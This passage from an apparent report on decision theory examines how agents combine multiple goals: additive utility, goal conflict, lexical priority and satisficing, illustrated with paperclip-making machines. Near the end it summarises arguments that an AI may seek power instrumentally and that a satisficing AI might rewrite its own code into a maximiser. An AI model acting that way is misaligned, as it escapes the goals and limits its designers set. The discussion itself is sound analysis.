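Its goals are even utility independent. When *y* is fixed, utility rises linearly with *x*, at a rate of 0.4 + 0.2*y*. This rate is always positive, so the agent ranks gambles over *x* in the same order whatever the value of *y*. The weights of 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8, and the interaction adds the remaining 0.2 when both goals succeed.

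Bacchus and Grove give a more familiar example. Someone assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy, and 0 to being neither. An even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is only 2, although the chances of health and of wealth are still one half each. Shoham notes that lowering the 5 to 3 would make health and wealth additively independent, since 3 is 2 plus 1. The person would prefer health to sickness and wealth to poverty in both cases, so we need the exact utilities to tell whether the two are additively independent.

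The interaction can also be negative. With *u* = 0.6*x* + 0.6*y* − 0.2*xy*, the joint bet is still worth 0.5, but the split bet is worth 0.6. A parent with two children in danger might have to choose between two plans. The first is certain to save exactly one child, with an even chance for each, and the second has an even chance of saving both or neither. Each child has the same chance of survival under both plans. A parent who couldn't bear to lose both might choose the first plan, and that choice violates none of the four axioms.

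### Should an agent care how its successes coincide?

Harsanyi's indifference condition would rule out the agent with *u* = 0.4*x* + 0.4*y* + 0.2*xy* if *x* and *y* were the two goals' own utilities. The two bets are equally good for each goal, so the condition requires indifference between them, but the agent prefers the joint bet. To keep the condition, we have to deny that *x* and *y* cover everything the agent wants.

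We could say that the agent has a third goal of succeeding on both of the others. This goal scores 1 if both succeed completely and 0 if either fails completely, as *xy* does. The utility function is then a weighted sum of three goals, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The bets are no longer equally good on every goal, because the third goal has a 50% chance of success under the joint bet and none under the split bet. The agent's preferences now satisfy Harsanyi's condition, and its choices haven't changed.

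Shoham says that, in principle, we can always find a set of yes-or-no factors whose separate contributions add up to a given utility function, although we might need a very large number of them. So if we are free to choose what counts as a goal, requiring the goals' contributions to add up only restricts how we divide up what the agent wants, and doesn't exclude any coherent agent.

Whether the third goal is itself one of the agent's terminal goals may depend on the case. The collector seems to want only matching pairs. The case of health and wealth is less clear. Someone who wants both together because healthy people can enjoy their money wants money at least partly as a means to enjoyment. If we describe the outcomes by how much enjoyment they contain, the interaction between health and wealth may disappear. The parent's choice is harder to explain away like this, because the parent may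 simply care that at least one child survives.

An agent should therefore care how its successes coincide only if it cares about the combinations themselves. If having both paperclips and stamps is worth no more to it than the value of each added together, it has no reason to prefer the joint bet. If it does value the combination, a simple sum over paperclips and stamps leaves out something it wants.

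### Sums that work only for certain outcomes

Anyone who asked this agent only about certain outcomes could conclude that its utility is a sum. Its utility function satisfies

1 + 1.25*u* = (1 + 0.5*x*)(1 + 0.5*y*).

Logarithms turn products into sums, so log(1 + 0.5*x*) + log(1 + 0.5*y*) ranks outcomes that are certain in the same order as *u*. But this sum misranks the bets. With natural logarithms, success on one goal scores about 0.41 and success on both scores about 0.81, so the joint and split bets have the same expected score. An agent can therefore have an additive ranking of certain outcomes without an additive utility function for gambles.

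In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu worked out when an additive ranking of certain outcomes exists. *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* (Wakker, 1991) summarises the result. If at least three goals affect the ranking, the main requirement is an independence condition. With only two, Debreu also needed another condition.

Under the independence condition, if two outcomes have the same level of one goal, changing that shared level doesn't affect which outcome the agent prefers. Suppose a machine wants paperclips, stamps and badges. The condition requires its exchange rate between paperclips and stamps to stay the same however many badges there are. But if the machine wants only paperclips and stamps, fixing the number of stamps leaves only paperclips to compare. The condition then requires only that the machine rank numbers of paperclips in the same way however many stamps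 there are, and likewise for stamps, so it doesn't limit the exchange rate between the two.

To see why that isn't enough, take a machine that gives one point for each paperclip, one for each stamp, and a bonus point for each matching pair. It always prefers more of either, so it meets the two-goal version of the condition. It scores some outcomes as follows:

| Paperclips | Stamps | Points |
|---|---|---|
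| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose we could rank these outcomes with a sum. The first two rows are equally good, so going from one paperclip to two must be worth as much as going from two stamps to four. The next two rows are equally good, so going from two paperclips to three must be worth as much as going from four stamps to six. Together, these mean that going from one paperclip to three must be worth as much as going from two stamps to six. The last two rows would then be equally good. But the machine prefers the first, by 8 points to 7, so no sum can represent even its ranking of outcomes that are certain.

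The Thomsen condition rules out this pattern by requiring that an agent indifferent within each of the first two pairs of outcomes also be indifferent within the third. Debreu used a slightly weaker requirement, the hexagon condition, for the same purpose.

A third goal makes this extra condition unnecessary because the other two can be measured against it. Suppose the machine also gives one point for each badge. With no stamps, a second paperclip is worth one badge. With two stamps, it also completes a pair, so it is worth two badges. The exchange rate between paperclips and badges therefore depends on the number of stamps, which violates the independence condition, so that condition alone is enough to exclude the machine.

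### How much checking the condition requires

Checking every group of goals would be a lot of work, since ten goals form 1,022 groups that leave out at least one goal. A theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968 makes this much easier. If two groups of goals overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of all the goals outside it, then their union, their intersection and the parts that they don't share are preferentially independent too. Keeney describes the theorem in his 1976 paper and proves a matching result for utility independence.

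For the machine with three goals, it's enough to check that paperclips and stamps as a pair are independent of badges, and that stamps and badges as a pair are independent of paperclips. Gorman's theorem then implies that the pair of paperclips and badges, and each goal by itself, are also independent of the rest. With ten goals, nine pairs are enough if each pair shares a goal with the next and together they include all ten. If the other technical conditions hold, Debreu's theorem then gives an additive ranking of outcomes that involve no uncertainty.

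Gorman's theorem requires a strict form of independence. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which a weaker form holds but the theorem fails. Roughly, under the weaker form, other goals can turn a preference into indifference but cannot reverse it. The collector of matching pairs has this kind of preference, since it prefers ten paperclips to nine when it has ten stamps but is indifferent when it has no stamps.

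The additive theorems also require the goals to be finely adjustable. Debreu assumed that preferences are continuous. Other versions assume solvability, which roughly means that the agent can offset a change in one goal exactly by adjusting another. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that at least three goals must be solvable if we rely on independence alone, or two if we add the Thomsen condition. A machine that can make only whole paperclips may not meet this requirement. It might still have an additive ranking, but these theorems wouldn't guarantee it.

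Abdellaoui and Gonzales add that the standard theorems require the agent to rank every combination of levels, including combinations that will never exist. They think this is less demanding than it sounds, because people can imagine outcomes that are far from possible. But it is a problem for goals that overlap in content, because nobody can imagine having ten paperclips and no office supplies.

### Counting the same thing twice

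When two goals overlap, valuing each separately and adding the results can count the shared part twice. Suppose the owner of a machine values each paperclip at 2 and each badge or stamp at 1. An engineer gives the machine two goals, metal goods (paperclips and badges) and desk goods (paperclips and stamps). The owner correctly scores metal goods as twice the number of paperclips plus the number of badges, and desk goods as twice the number of paperclips plus the number of stamps. If the engineer adds the two scores, each paperclip counts for 4 instead of 2.

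The mistake can change what the machine does. Suppose it can make either ten paperclips, or fifteen badges and fifteen stamps. The owner values the paperclips at 20 and the badges and stamps at 30 in total. The engineer's sum gives 40 for the paperclips and 30 for the badges and stamps, so the machine makes the paperclips. Something similar could happen to an AI with separate rewards for obeying the law and avoiding fraud, if the first reward already covered fraud.

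The machine that counts paperclips twice is coherent, but it maximises a utility function that isn't the owner's. Counting something towards two goals isn't always a mistake. An agent might want both metal goods and desk goods for their own sake, and then a paperclip could be worth 4 to it. We can test this by asking how many badges would make up for losing one paperclip. The owner would say two, and this other agent would say four.

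One way to correct the engineer's sum is to subtract the shared part once. The metal goods score plus the desk goods score, minus twice the number of paperclips, gives the owner's true utility. The same correction works when goods within a group interact. The true utility is then the value of the paperclips and badges with no stamps, plus the value of the paperclips and stamps with no badges, minus the value of the paperclips alone. This is valid as long as badges and stamps are additively independent whenever the number of paperclips is fixed. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence, and show that it holds exactly when we can write the utility function as a sum of two terms, one for paperclips and badges and one for paperclips and stamps.

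With more groups, the corresponding condition is generalised additive independence. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) explains that under this condition, preferences over gambles depend only on the probabilities within each group, and the groups may overlap. Goals can therefore interact within a group, but the utility function is still much simpler than one that allows every possible interaction.

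We can't tell from the terms in such a sum alone how much the agent values each group, because only the total has to match the agent's preferences. We could put the whole value of the paperclips into the metal goods term, or split it equally between metal goods and desk goods, without changing the total. We could even give each paperclip a value of 5 in the first term and −3 in the second, which would make paperclips look bad for the desk.

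## When goals conflict

Some sets of goals can never be achieved together, while others conflict only in certain situations. Conflicts also differ in how much the agent has to give up.

### Goals that no situation could satisfy

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes aliens who offer to pay us to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. We couldn't optimise for this goal however much they paid, because it contradicts itself. If success scores 1 and failure 0, an agent that understood the goal would expect a score of 0 from everything it could do, so the goal would give it no reason to prefer one action to another.

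But an agent might still have such a goal. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that wants to disprove modus ponens within classical logic. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us conclude B from A and "if A, then B". Armstrong calls disproving it "a perfectly fine goal for an intelligence to have". He says the AI would quickly realise it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

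These claims are compatible because Arbital's is about pursuing a goal successfully and Armstrong's is about having one. The examples also differ in how obvious the impossibility is. An AI that gave classical logic a one-in-a-billion chance of being inconsistent would have a reason to study logic. It would have no such reason to rearrange the apples, because anyone who knows what "even" and "odd" mean can see that nothing would work. An impossible goal can therefore guide an agent's actions only while the agent isn't certain it's impossible.

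Impossible goals are hard to detect from outside. Armstrong counts an agent as having goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, we can assume that it wants ice cream. But an AI that wants to disprove modus ponens will fail from every starting position, so an observer would have to look at what it attempted.

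Having two goals that are possible separately but not together is less strange than having one impossible goal. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.6 to having an even number of apples and 0.4 to having an odd number. It makes the number even if it can, which is coherent. Since adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change an agent's preferences, it behaves like an agent that gives 0.2 to an even number and nothing to an odd one. The second goal only makes it care less about the first. With equal weights, the goals would cancel out and the agent wouldn't care how many apples there were.

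The goals of having an even number of something and having an odd number cancel out because every whole number is one or the other, so exactly one goal is always met. Other inconsistent goals can both fail. *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2009) gives the example of a person who wants to drink ten glasses of water every day and also wants to abstain from drinking H2O. Drinking five glasses would fail both goals. If each goal is all or nothing, the person should drink either ten glasses or none, since a compromise is the worst option.

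A set of three or more goals can also be inconsistent even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose a machine wants more paperclips than stamps, more stamps than badges, and more badges than paperclips. It can achieve any two of these goals but not all three.

Edvardsson Björnberg thinks such conflicts rarely occur within one agent, because agents don't adopt goals that contradict each other. Conflicts are easier to find between agents, or between parts of one organisation. In Sweden, the National Food Administration wanted to lower the temperature in places where people handled food from 8°C to 4°C, for hygiene. The Work Environment Authority wanted to raise it to 12°C, for the workers' health. Each authority's goal made sense by itself, but a government that adopted both would have inconsistent goals.

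### Goals that clash only in some situations

Moral philosophers have debated whether a conflict in one situation shows that the principles behind it are inconsistent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children to save. If she refuses, both will be killed. She seems to be required to save each child, but she can't save both, so a morality with these requirements looks inconsistent.

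The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus rejected this inference in her 1980 paper "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency". According to the abstract on PhilArchive, she argued that dilemmas are real, and that guilt can be appropriate in them, but that they don't make moral codes inconsistent. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they could all be true together. Marcus proposed a similar test for rules: "rules are consistent if there are possible circumstances in which no conflict will emerge" (quoted in McConnell 1988, *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*). Sophie's duties to her children pass this test because she could protect them both if there were no guard.

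Two goals are compatible if some possible situation would satisfy both. A machine can want at least 30 paperclips and at least 40 stamps without contradiction, because it could have enough material for both. It could never satisfy the goals of having an even number of apples and an odd number of apples at the same time, however much material it had.

McConnell accepts the definition but says it is no comfort to someone facing a dilemma. His example is a defence attorney who must keep her client's disclosures secret and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could meet both obligations in a world where clients never lied under oath, but knowing this doesn't help her decide what to do about the client who has just lied. McConnell concludes that dilemmas bother people because they want a moral theory to pick out one action, and a theory that generates dilemmas recommends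 incompatible actions. He doesn't think inconsistency is what bothers them.

He is right that consistency is a low standard, for goals as well, because an agent with consistent goals still needs a rule for combining them. Marcus's test instead checks whether the conflict gives the agent a reason to think something is wrong with the goals themselves.

Conflicts between goals are also less puzzling than conflicts between duties. If Sophie ought to save one child and ought to save the other, it seems to follow that she ought to save both. If people ought to do only what they can do, then she can save both, which is false. McConnell explains that anyone who believes in such dilemmas has to give up one of these principles. Goals don't raise this problem, because people often want what they can't have. The machine's inability to make enough of both products is no evidence that it doesn't want both.

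### Boundary conditions

Software engineers have a more precise way to describe goals that clash only sometimes. Requirements engineering establishes what a system should do before anyone builds it, and the goals usually come from several people with different concerns. In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) studied how to manage the resulting conflicts, especially a weak kind called divergence, which is common in practice.

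Van Lamsweerde (2001), in *Building Formal Requirements Models for Reliable Software*, restates the definition. Goals are divergent if there is a boundary condition, which is a circumstance that meets three requirements:

- Given the facts about the system's surroundings, the goals can't all hold when the circumstance occurs.
- If we drop any one of the goals, the rest can hold together in that circumstance.
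- The circumstance is possible, and it isn't just a restatement of the fact that the goals aren't all achieved.

The last requirement stops us from explaining every failure by saying that the goals clash whenever the system fails to achieve them all.

For the machine whose goals are at least 30 paperclips and at least 40 stamps, the boundary condition is having fewer than 70 units of material. With 60 units, for example, the machine can reach either target alone, but not both. With 70 units or more, the goals don't conflict.

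Van Lamsweerde notes that plain inconsistency is a special case of divergence. If two goals contradict each other, almost any circumstance in which each could be achieved alone will serve as a boundary condition. For example, the goal of having an even number of apples conflicts with the goal of having an odd number, whether or not it rains.

His own example comes from plans for controlling trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. When a train was accelerating, safety limited how far the speed commanded by the system could exceed the train's actual speed. The permitted margin depended on the distance to the next obstacle. For a smooth ride, the commanded speed also had to be more than 7 miles per hour above the actual speed. Both requirements can be met when the track ahead is clear. But if an obstacle is close enough to reduce the permitted margin to 7 miles per hour or less, no commanded speed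 satisfies both. Van Lamsweerde resolves the conflict by making an exception to the goal of a smooth ride.

The definition needs care when a boundary condition covers many situations. Luo, Wan and colleagues discuss a mine pump controller in *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021). The controller should turn the pump on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The obvious boundary condition is that high water and methane occur together.

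A more complicated condition also passes the formal test. It covers five circumstances, but only one is a real conflict between the goals. In the other four, the water is high and the pump then stays off or stops, which breaks the flooding goal even without the explosion goal. Luo and colleagues point out that this can mislead engineers about what to fix first. An existing method for estimating each condition's likelihood ranked the complicated one above the obvious one, but the order reversed when the researchers removed the four irrelevant circumstances.

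The machine's boundary condition, "fewer than 70 units", has the same defect because it includes cases where the goals don't conflict. With 35 units, for example, the machine can't make 40 stamps even if it makes no paperclips. With fewer than 30, it can't reach either target. The two goals conflict only when the machine has between 40 and 69 units.

Finding every boundary condition is difficult in a realistic system. Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) wrote a genetic algorithm, a search program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, to look for them automatically. Such searches can find more conditions than engineers can deal with. Luo and colleagues mention a case study, London Ambulance Service, with over 100 boundary conditions. They also found that many of the conditions identified by an existing method were redundant. To test whether one condition is redundant,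 they exclude the situations that another covers. If what is left is no longer a boundary condition, the other condition already captures that clash. For example, once engineers know that the machine's targets clash below 70 units, they don't need a separate warning for 60.

An agent could therefore pursue several goals without trouble for a long time only because no boundary condition had occurred. A mine pump could work well for years without anyone learning what it would do when high water and methane occurred together.

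### Open-ended goals and scarce resources

Once the machine has met a target such as 40 stamps, it can use its material for something else. An open-ended goal, such as having as many stamps as possible, is never finished. Two open-ended goals that need the same limited resource therefore conflict however much of it there is, because every unit used for one could have been used for the other. They are still consistent by Marcus's test, because the machine could have had two separate supplies, one suitable only for paperclips and the other only for stamps.

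How the machine responds to the conflict depends on its combination rule. Suppose it has 100 units, and let *p* be the number of paperclips and *s* the number of stamps. One version of the machine maximises 2*p* + *s*. The other maximises 2√*p* + √*s*, so that each extra paperclip or stamp adds less than the one before. Their scores for some possible outcomes are:

| Paperclips | Stamps | 2*p* + *s* | 2√*p* + √*s* |
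|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 20.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 180 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 21.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |

The version that maximises 2*p* + *s* makes 100 paperclips and no stamps, because a unit of material is worth 2 points as a paperclip and 1 as a stamp, however many of each the machine has already made. With a million units, it would make a million paperclips and still no stamps.

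The other version makes 80 paperclips and 20 stamps. If it made only paperclips, the hundredth would add about 0.1 points, while a first stamp would add 1, so it should switch some material to stamps. It should keep switching until an extra paperclip and an extra stamp would add the same number of points. With *p* paperclips and *s* stamps, an extra paperclip adds roughly 1/√*p* points and an extra stamp roughly 1/(2√*s*). These are equal when there are four times as many paperclips as stamps, however much material there is.

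Both versions of the agent face the same conflict, since neither can have both 100 paperclips and 100 stamps. Yet the first appears to care only about paperclips. An agent can have a terminal goal and never act on it if another goal always offers a better use of the resource.

A change in circumstances would reveal the difference between such an agent and a single-minded one. If someone invented a press that made three stamps from one unit, the first version would switch from making paperclips to making only stamps, because a unit would then be worth 3 points as stamps and 2 as a paperclip. A machine that wanted only paperclips would ignore the press. The two machines would have behaved identically before the press was invented, so an observer can't identify an agent's terminal goals just by listing what it has pursued so far.

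Besides scarce resources, Edvardsson Björnberg mentions two other sources of conflict between goals: laws and traditions, and general facts about the world. The Church's rules create a conflict for someone who wants to be both married and a Roman Catholic cardinal. Someone who wants to be drunk twenty-four hours a day and also become a skilful violinist has conflicting goals because of how human bodies work. More money would resolve neither conflict, although a change in the Church's rules would resolve the first.

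She also distinguishes hard conflicts from soft ones. A council that can afford either a football field or an ice-hockey rink faces a hard conflict, because it can't sensibly spend half the money on each, even though the two goals don't contradict each other. The conflict is softer if the council wants to improve care for old people and renovate its playgrounds, because it can spend more on one and less on the other.

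Whether an agent splits its resources between its goals depends on which divisions are possible and on how it values them. Both versions of the machine could divide their material, but only one would. The version that maximises 2*p* + *s* would make only paperclips, however mild the conflict.

### Goals that help each other

Goals can also help each other. Edvardsson Björnberg names four relations that affect how well a set of goals fits together: conflict, support, the relation of means to ends, and operationalisation.

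One goal supports another when achieving it makes the other easier to achieve. A means is a special case, in which the agent adopts one goal in order to promote another. Edvardsson Björnberg illustrates the difference with a government that wants to protect biodiversity in the North Sea and reduce unemployment among professionals. To protect biodiversity, it draws up action programmes for endangered species. The programmes require specialised marine biologists, so they also help reduce unemployment. The government didn't adopt them for that reason, so they support its employment goal without being a means to it.

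One possible definition is that one goal supports another if achieving it raises the probability of achieving the other. Edvardsson Björnberg considers this definition, which would allow for degrees of support, but notes that one event can cause another and still make it less likely, if it also lowers the chance of a more effective cause. The definition also has the opposite problem, because one event can make another more likely without helping to cause it, as when paperclips and stamps tend to arrive together because they share a van.

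Operationalisation means making a goal more specific to make it easier to act on. For instance, the United Nations goal of improving maternal health has a sub-goal of reducing the maternal mortality ratio by three quarters. This can go wrong. Edvardsson Björnberg imagines a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It decides to raise the percentage of sex crimes it solves, and then to do so by removing from its list any it hasn't solved within three weeks. Each step makes the previous goal more specific, but the last one does nothing to solve violent crimes. The police have no conflict between terminal goals, although someone who mistook the sub-goal for a terminal goal might think they did.

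Means and operationalisation mostly connect a terminal goal to the instrumental goals below it. Terminal goals can also support or conflict with each other, and the same two goals can support each other at one time and conflict at another, often when they share a useful means.

Suppose the paperclip-and-stamp machine starts with 10 units of material, just enough to build a mine that will produce 100 more. A machine with either goal alone would build the mine, and a machine with both has more reason to. The goals don't conflict until the mine starts producing, when the machine has to decide what to make.

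Many goals go through a cooperative stage like this. Armstrong notes that an agent would generally benefit from gaining power and becoming more intelligent, whatever its final goals. An agent with several goals could therefore spend a long time acquiring resources useful for all of them, and its behaviour would reveal little about how it would later divide those resources among its goals.

Two goals don't always conflict. If the machine wants only 30 paperclips and 40 stamps, the mine's 100 units are enough for both. If the mine produced only 50 units, the machine would reach a boundary condition as soon as it finished digging. Edvardsson Björnberg points out that conflicting goals can become compatible when someone discovers a new way to achieve them.

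### Wanting both and intending both

Some philosophers think it is irrational to have conflicting goals. Whether they are right depends on whether "goal" means something an agent wants or something it has decided to do. In Edvardsson Björnberg's example, it makes sense to say "I desire to visit the city hall tonight, but I won't", but it normally doesn't make sense to say "I *intend* to visit the city hall tonight, but I won't", because an intention involves a commitment to act.

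The philosopher Michael Bratman made this commitment central to his theory of planning agents. In his theory, an agent's desires may conflict, but its intentions should be jointly achievable, given what it believes. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a similar requirement into their formal theory of intention. They allowed an agent's desires to be inconsistent, but required the desires it chose to pursue to be consistent with each other. They called these chosen desires "goals", a narrower use of the word than in this report.

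The requirement makes sense because agents plan around their intentions. In another of Edvardsson Björnberg's examples, someone who has adopted the goal of submitting a philosophy paper on Thursday will typically stop considering whether to spend the rest of the week climbing in remote mountains. The example draws on Bratman's idea that intentions filter out incompatible options. Intentions that couldn't all succeed would filter out too much, or lead to plans that were bound to fail. If the machine had 100 units of material and intended to make 100 paperclips and 100 stamps, it might order packaging for 200 items, which it wouldn't do if it merely wanted to make that many.

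Edvardsson Björnberg thinks that goals work much like intentions, since people usually adopt them to regulate what they do. Conflicting goals are therefore more of a problem than conflicting desires, because they guide action in different directions. But she denies that having them is always irrational. It can be hard to know in advance whether goals will conflict, and nearly every person and institution has some that do. Avoiding all conflict would mean avoiding any goal that involved a real commitment, since any such goal might clash with another. She also suggests that conflicts can be useful, because they lead people to reconsider their priorities and look for new ways to achieve their goals.

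These arguments are persuasive about goals that might conflict one day. They are weaker when an agent already knows that it can't achieve both of two goals but intends to anyway. Bratman's distinction between wanting and intending handles that case better, because it lets the agent keep both terminal goals but requires it to change its plans so that its intentions are jointly achievable, as far as it can tell.

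Suppose the machine believes it has 80 units of material and intends to make 30 paperclips and 40 stamps. It then discovers it has only 60 units. It can no longer rationally intend to reach both targets, so it needs some way of choosing which one to miss. It doesn't have to stop wanting what it has given up for now. If another 10 units arrive before it has used any material, it can go back to its original plan.

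## Choosing by priority, threshold or compromise

An agent that can't achieve all its goals needs a rule for deciding which to give up. A weighted sum is one such rule, but people often want a machine, or themselves, to choose differently. They may want to put safety before everything else, to achieve enough of each goal, or to strike a balance between the goals.

### Strict priority

Under *lexical priority*, an agent ranks its goals, and a lower goal counts only when the options tie on every higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. If the paperclip-and-stamp machine ranks paperclips first, it prefers eleven paperclips and no stamps to ten paperclips and a million stamps.

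When outcomes are uncertain, the machine compares the expected number of paperclips first. Suppose one option gives it ten paperclips and a million stamps for certain, and another gives it ten paperclips, no stamps, and a one-in-a-billion chance of an eleventh paperclip. It takes the second option, and would do so however small the chance and however many stamps it gave up.

These preferences break the continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function represents them. The machine prefers ten paperclips and a stamp to ten paperclips alone, and ten paperclips alone to nine. Continuity requires that the machine prefer some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to the middle one. But the machine rejects every such gamble, because any chance of getting only nine paperclips brings the expected number of paperclips below ten. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman,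 2025) gives a similar proof for an agent that regards one outcome as so unsafe that no benefit justifies any risk of it.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms, but not continuity, still maximises expected utility. Its utilities are then lists of numbers, which it compares in order, using later entries only to break ties. The machine's list has paperclips first and stamps second, so the machine has one stable ranking of outcomes and its choices are coherent.

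Giving the first goal infinite weight doesn't work as well as comparing lists. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs. All three would cure the patient, but they have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 chance of causing a fatal reaction. If a death is infinitely bad, each drug has an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to avoid the first. Comparing lists correctly favors the third drug, because it has the lowest chance of death.

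Finite scores can imitate priority as long as nothing is uncertain. Smith mentions a possible scale on which the first headache has a disutility of 1, the second adds ½, the third ¼, and so on. No number of headaches adds up to 2, so a death with a disutility of 2 is worse than any number of them. He objects that this values some people's wellbeing less than others'. That objection doesn't apply to stamps. The machine could score outcomes by *p* + *s*/(*s* + 1), where *p* is the number of paperclips and *s* the number of stamps, and no number of stamps would make up for losing a whole paperclip. But it would give up a 40% chance of a paperclip for its first stamp, which a machine with strict priorities would never do.

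### When the first goal is never finished

If an agent's higher-priority goal is open-ended, almost nothing is left for the lower-priority one. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers a donor who believes that an artistic masterpiece is worth more than large improvements to the lives of any number of poor people. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece, given enough training and money, so the search for one could absorb all charitable donations and leave nothing for the poor.

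The machine is in the same position. It can turn each unit of material into a paperclip, and when the material runs out, it can look for more or guard the paperclips it has. It would make a stamp only if no other use of the same time and material had any chance of getting it another paperclip.

The machine that maximises 2*p* + *s* also made only paperclips, but it would switch to stamps if a new press made three stamps from each unit. The machine with strict priorities would keep making paperclips no matter how many stamps the press could make from each unit.

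Priority works better when the first goal can be fully achieved and many options achieve it equally well. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an agent that wants first to achieve some goal and second to take as little time as possible. If several routes are certain to reach a destination, the agent can choose the fastest. In practice, one route will usually be very slightly more reliable than the others, and the agent will take it however slow it is.

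Engineers can avoid this by treating near ties as ties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents that rule out every action whose estimated value for the first goal is more than a small margin below the best, then pick whichever remaining action is best for the second goal. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, some of these agents learn to follow strict priorities exactly. One condition is that the margin is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, and designers usually can't know that difference in advance.

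A larger margin gives the second goal some influence, but it can make the agent's choices unstable. Suppose the machine treats options as tied if they are within one paperclip of the best, then picks the tied option with the most stamps. It can have ten paperclips and no stamps, nine paperclips and five stamps, or eight paperclips and ten stamps. The third option falls outside the margin, so the machine chooses the second. If the first option disappears, the best available is nine paperclips, which brings the third option within the margin, and the machine chooses that instead. Its choice between the second and third options depends on whether the first is available, even though it would not choose the first.

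### Ignoring small chances

Another way to make room for the lesser goal is to ignore the higher one when its chance of success is below some cut-off, such as 1%. Huemer shows that this leads to a paradox. Suppose a donor values an artistic masterpiece above any amount of help for the poor. The donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to continue working. If funded, each has an independent 0.9% chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift alone falls below the cut-off, so the donor should give that $10,000 to the poor instead. But funding both artists gives about a 1.8% chance of at least one masterpiece, which is above the cut-off, so the donor should fund both. Under this rule, each gift is wrong whether or not the donor makes the other, yet making both is right.

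The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 that defenders of lexical priority should let agents ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith develops the idea but counts a risk as negligible if the event would be sufficiently *abnormal* rather than improbable. This test may suit moral theory, but it would be harder to build into a machine, which would need to measure abnormality as well as estimate probabilities.

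### Enough of one goal, then the other

A threshold limits the first goal. The machine might make 30 paperclips and then use the remaining material for stamps. With 60 units of material, it would make 30 of each, whereas a machine that put an open-ended paperclip goal first would make 60 paperclips. Settling for "good enough" is usually called *satisficing*.

A target of 30 paperclips doesn't by itself determine what the machine does when it can't make 30. If every paperclip up to the thirtieth counts, a machine with only 20 units makes 20 paperclips. If only reaching the target counts, it makes 20 stamps, because 20 paperclips are no better than none. The thirtieth paperclip is then worth more than any number of stamps, and paperclips beyond it add no value.

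Uncertainty brings back the problem the threshold was supposed to solve. The machine can never be completely sure that it has 30 paperclips, since it might have miscounted or someone might steal a few. A spare paperclip, a second count or a better lock would each make it slightly more certain. If reaching the target has strict priority, the machine will pursue all of these before the first stamp. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong similarly says that an agent with a cap on its utility might "obsessively count" the paperclips it already has.

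Armstrong's own satisficer aims for a certain *expected* number of paperclips. If its target is nine, it can stop without recounting once it is 90% sure of having built ten, because 90% of ten is nine. But as one commenter pointed out, it would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that capped the count at nine before calculating the expectation would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips, but it would also keep recounting them to become more certain.

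Armstrong argued that his satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. If reaching the target required a complicated plan, and rewriting its own code was easy, the simplest solution might be to become a maximiser and let the maximiser work out the details. Another commenter gave the example of Sally the Satisficer, whose target is nine paperclips and who goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected number at the start is 8.5, below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser, because she would then hold out for ten, which raises the expected number to nine.

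Others replied that she could avoid this by choosing a whole plan at the start. She could, but she would choose the same plan as a maximiser. The example also depends on her expecting to fall short of her target. If she already expects to reach it, she has no reason to rewrite herself, although her rule would still allow it.

A second goal can give a machine that only needs enough paperclips a reason not to become a paperclip maximiser. Suppose it considers only options with at least a 90% chance of enough paperclips, and chooses the one that yields the most stamps. It won't become a paperclip maximiser, because that would use up material it could have made into stamps. But nothing limits how many stamps it will try to make, and it treats the chance of having enough paperclips oddly. It would let that chance fall from 99% to 90% for one extra stamp, but not to 89.9% for a million.

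This rule also breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the machine maximises the number of stamps if its chance of having enough paperclips is at least 90%, and otherwise maximises that chance. It prefers a 90% chance with 100 stamps to a 95% chance with ten. Now give each option a 50% chance of yielding nothing. The chances of having enough paperclips fall to 45% and 47.5%, both below the threshold, so the machine now prefers the second option.

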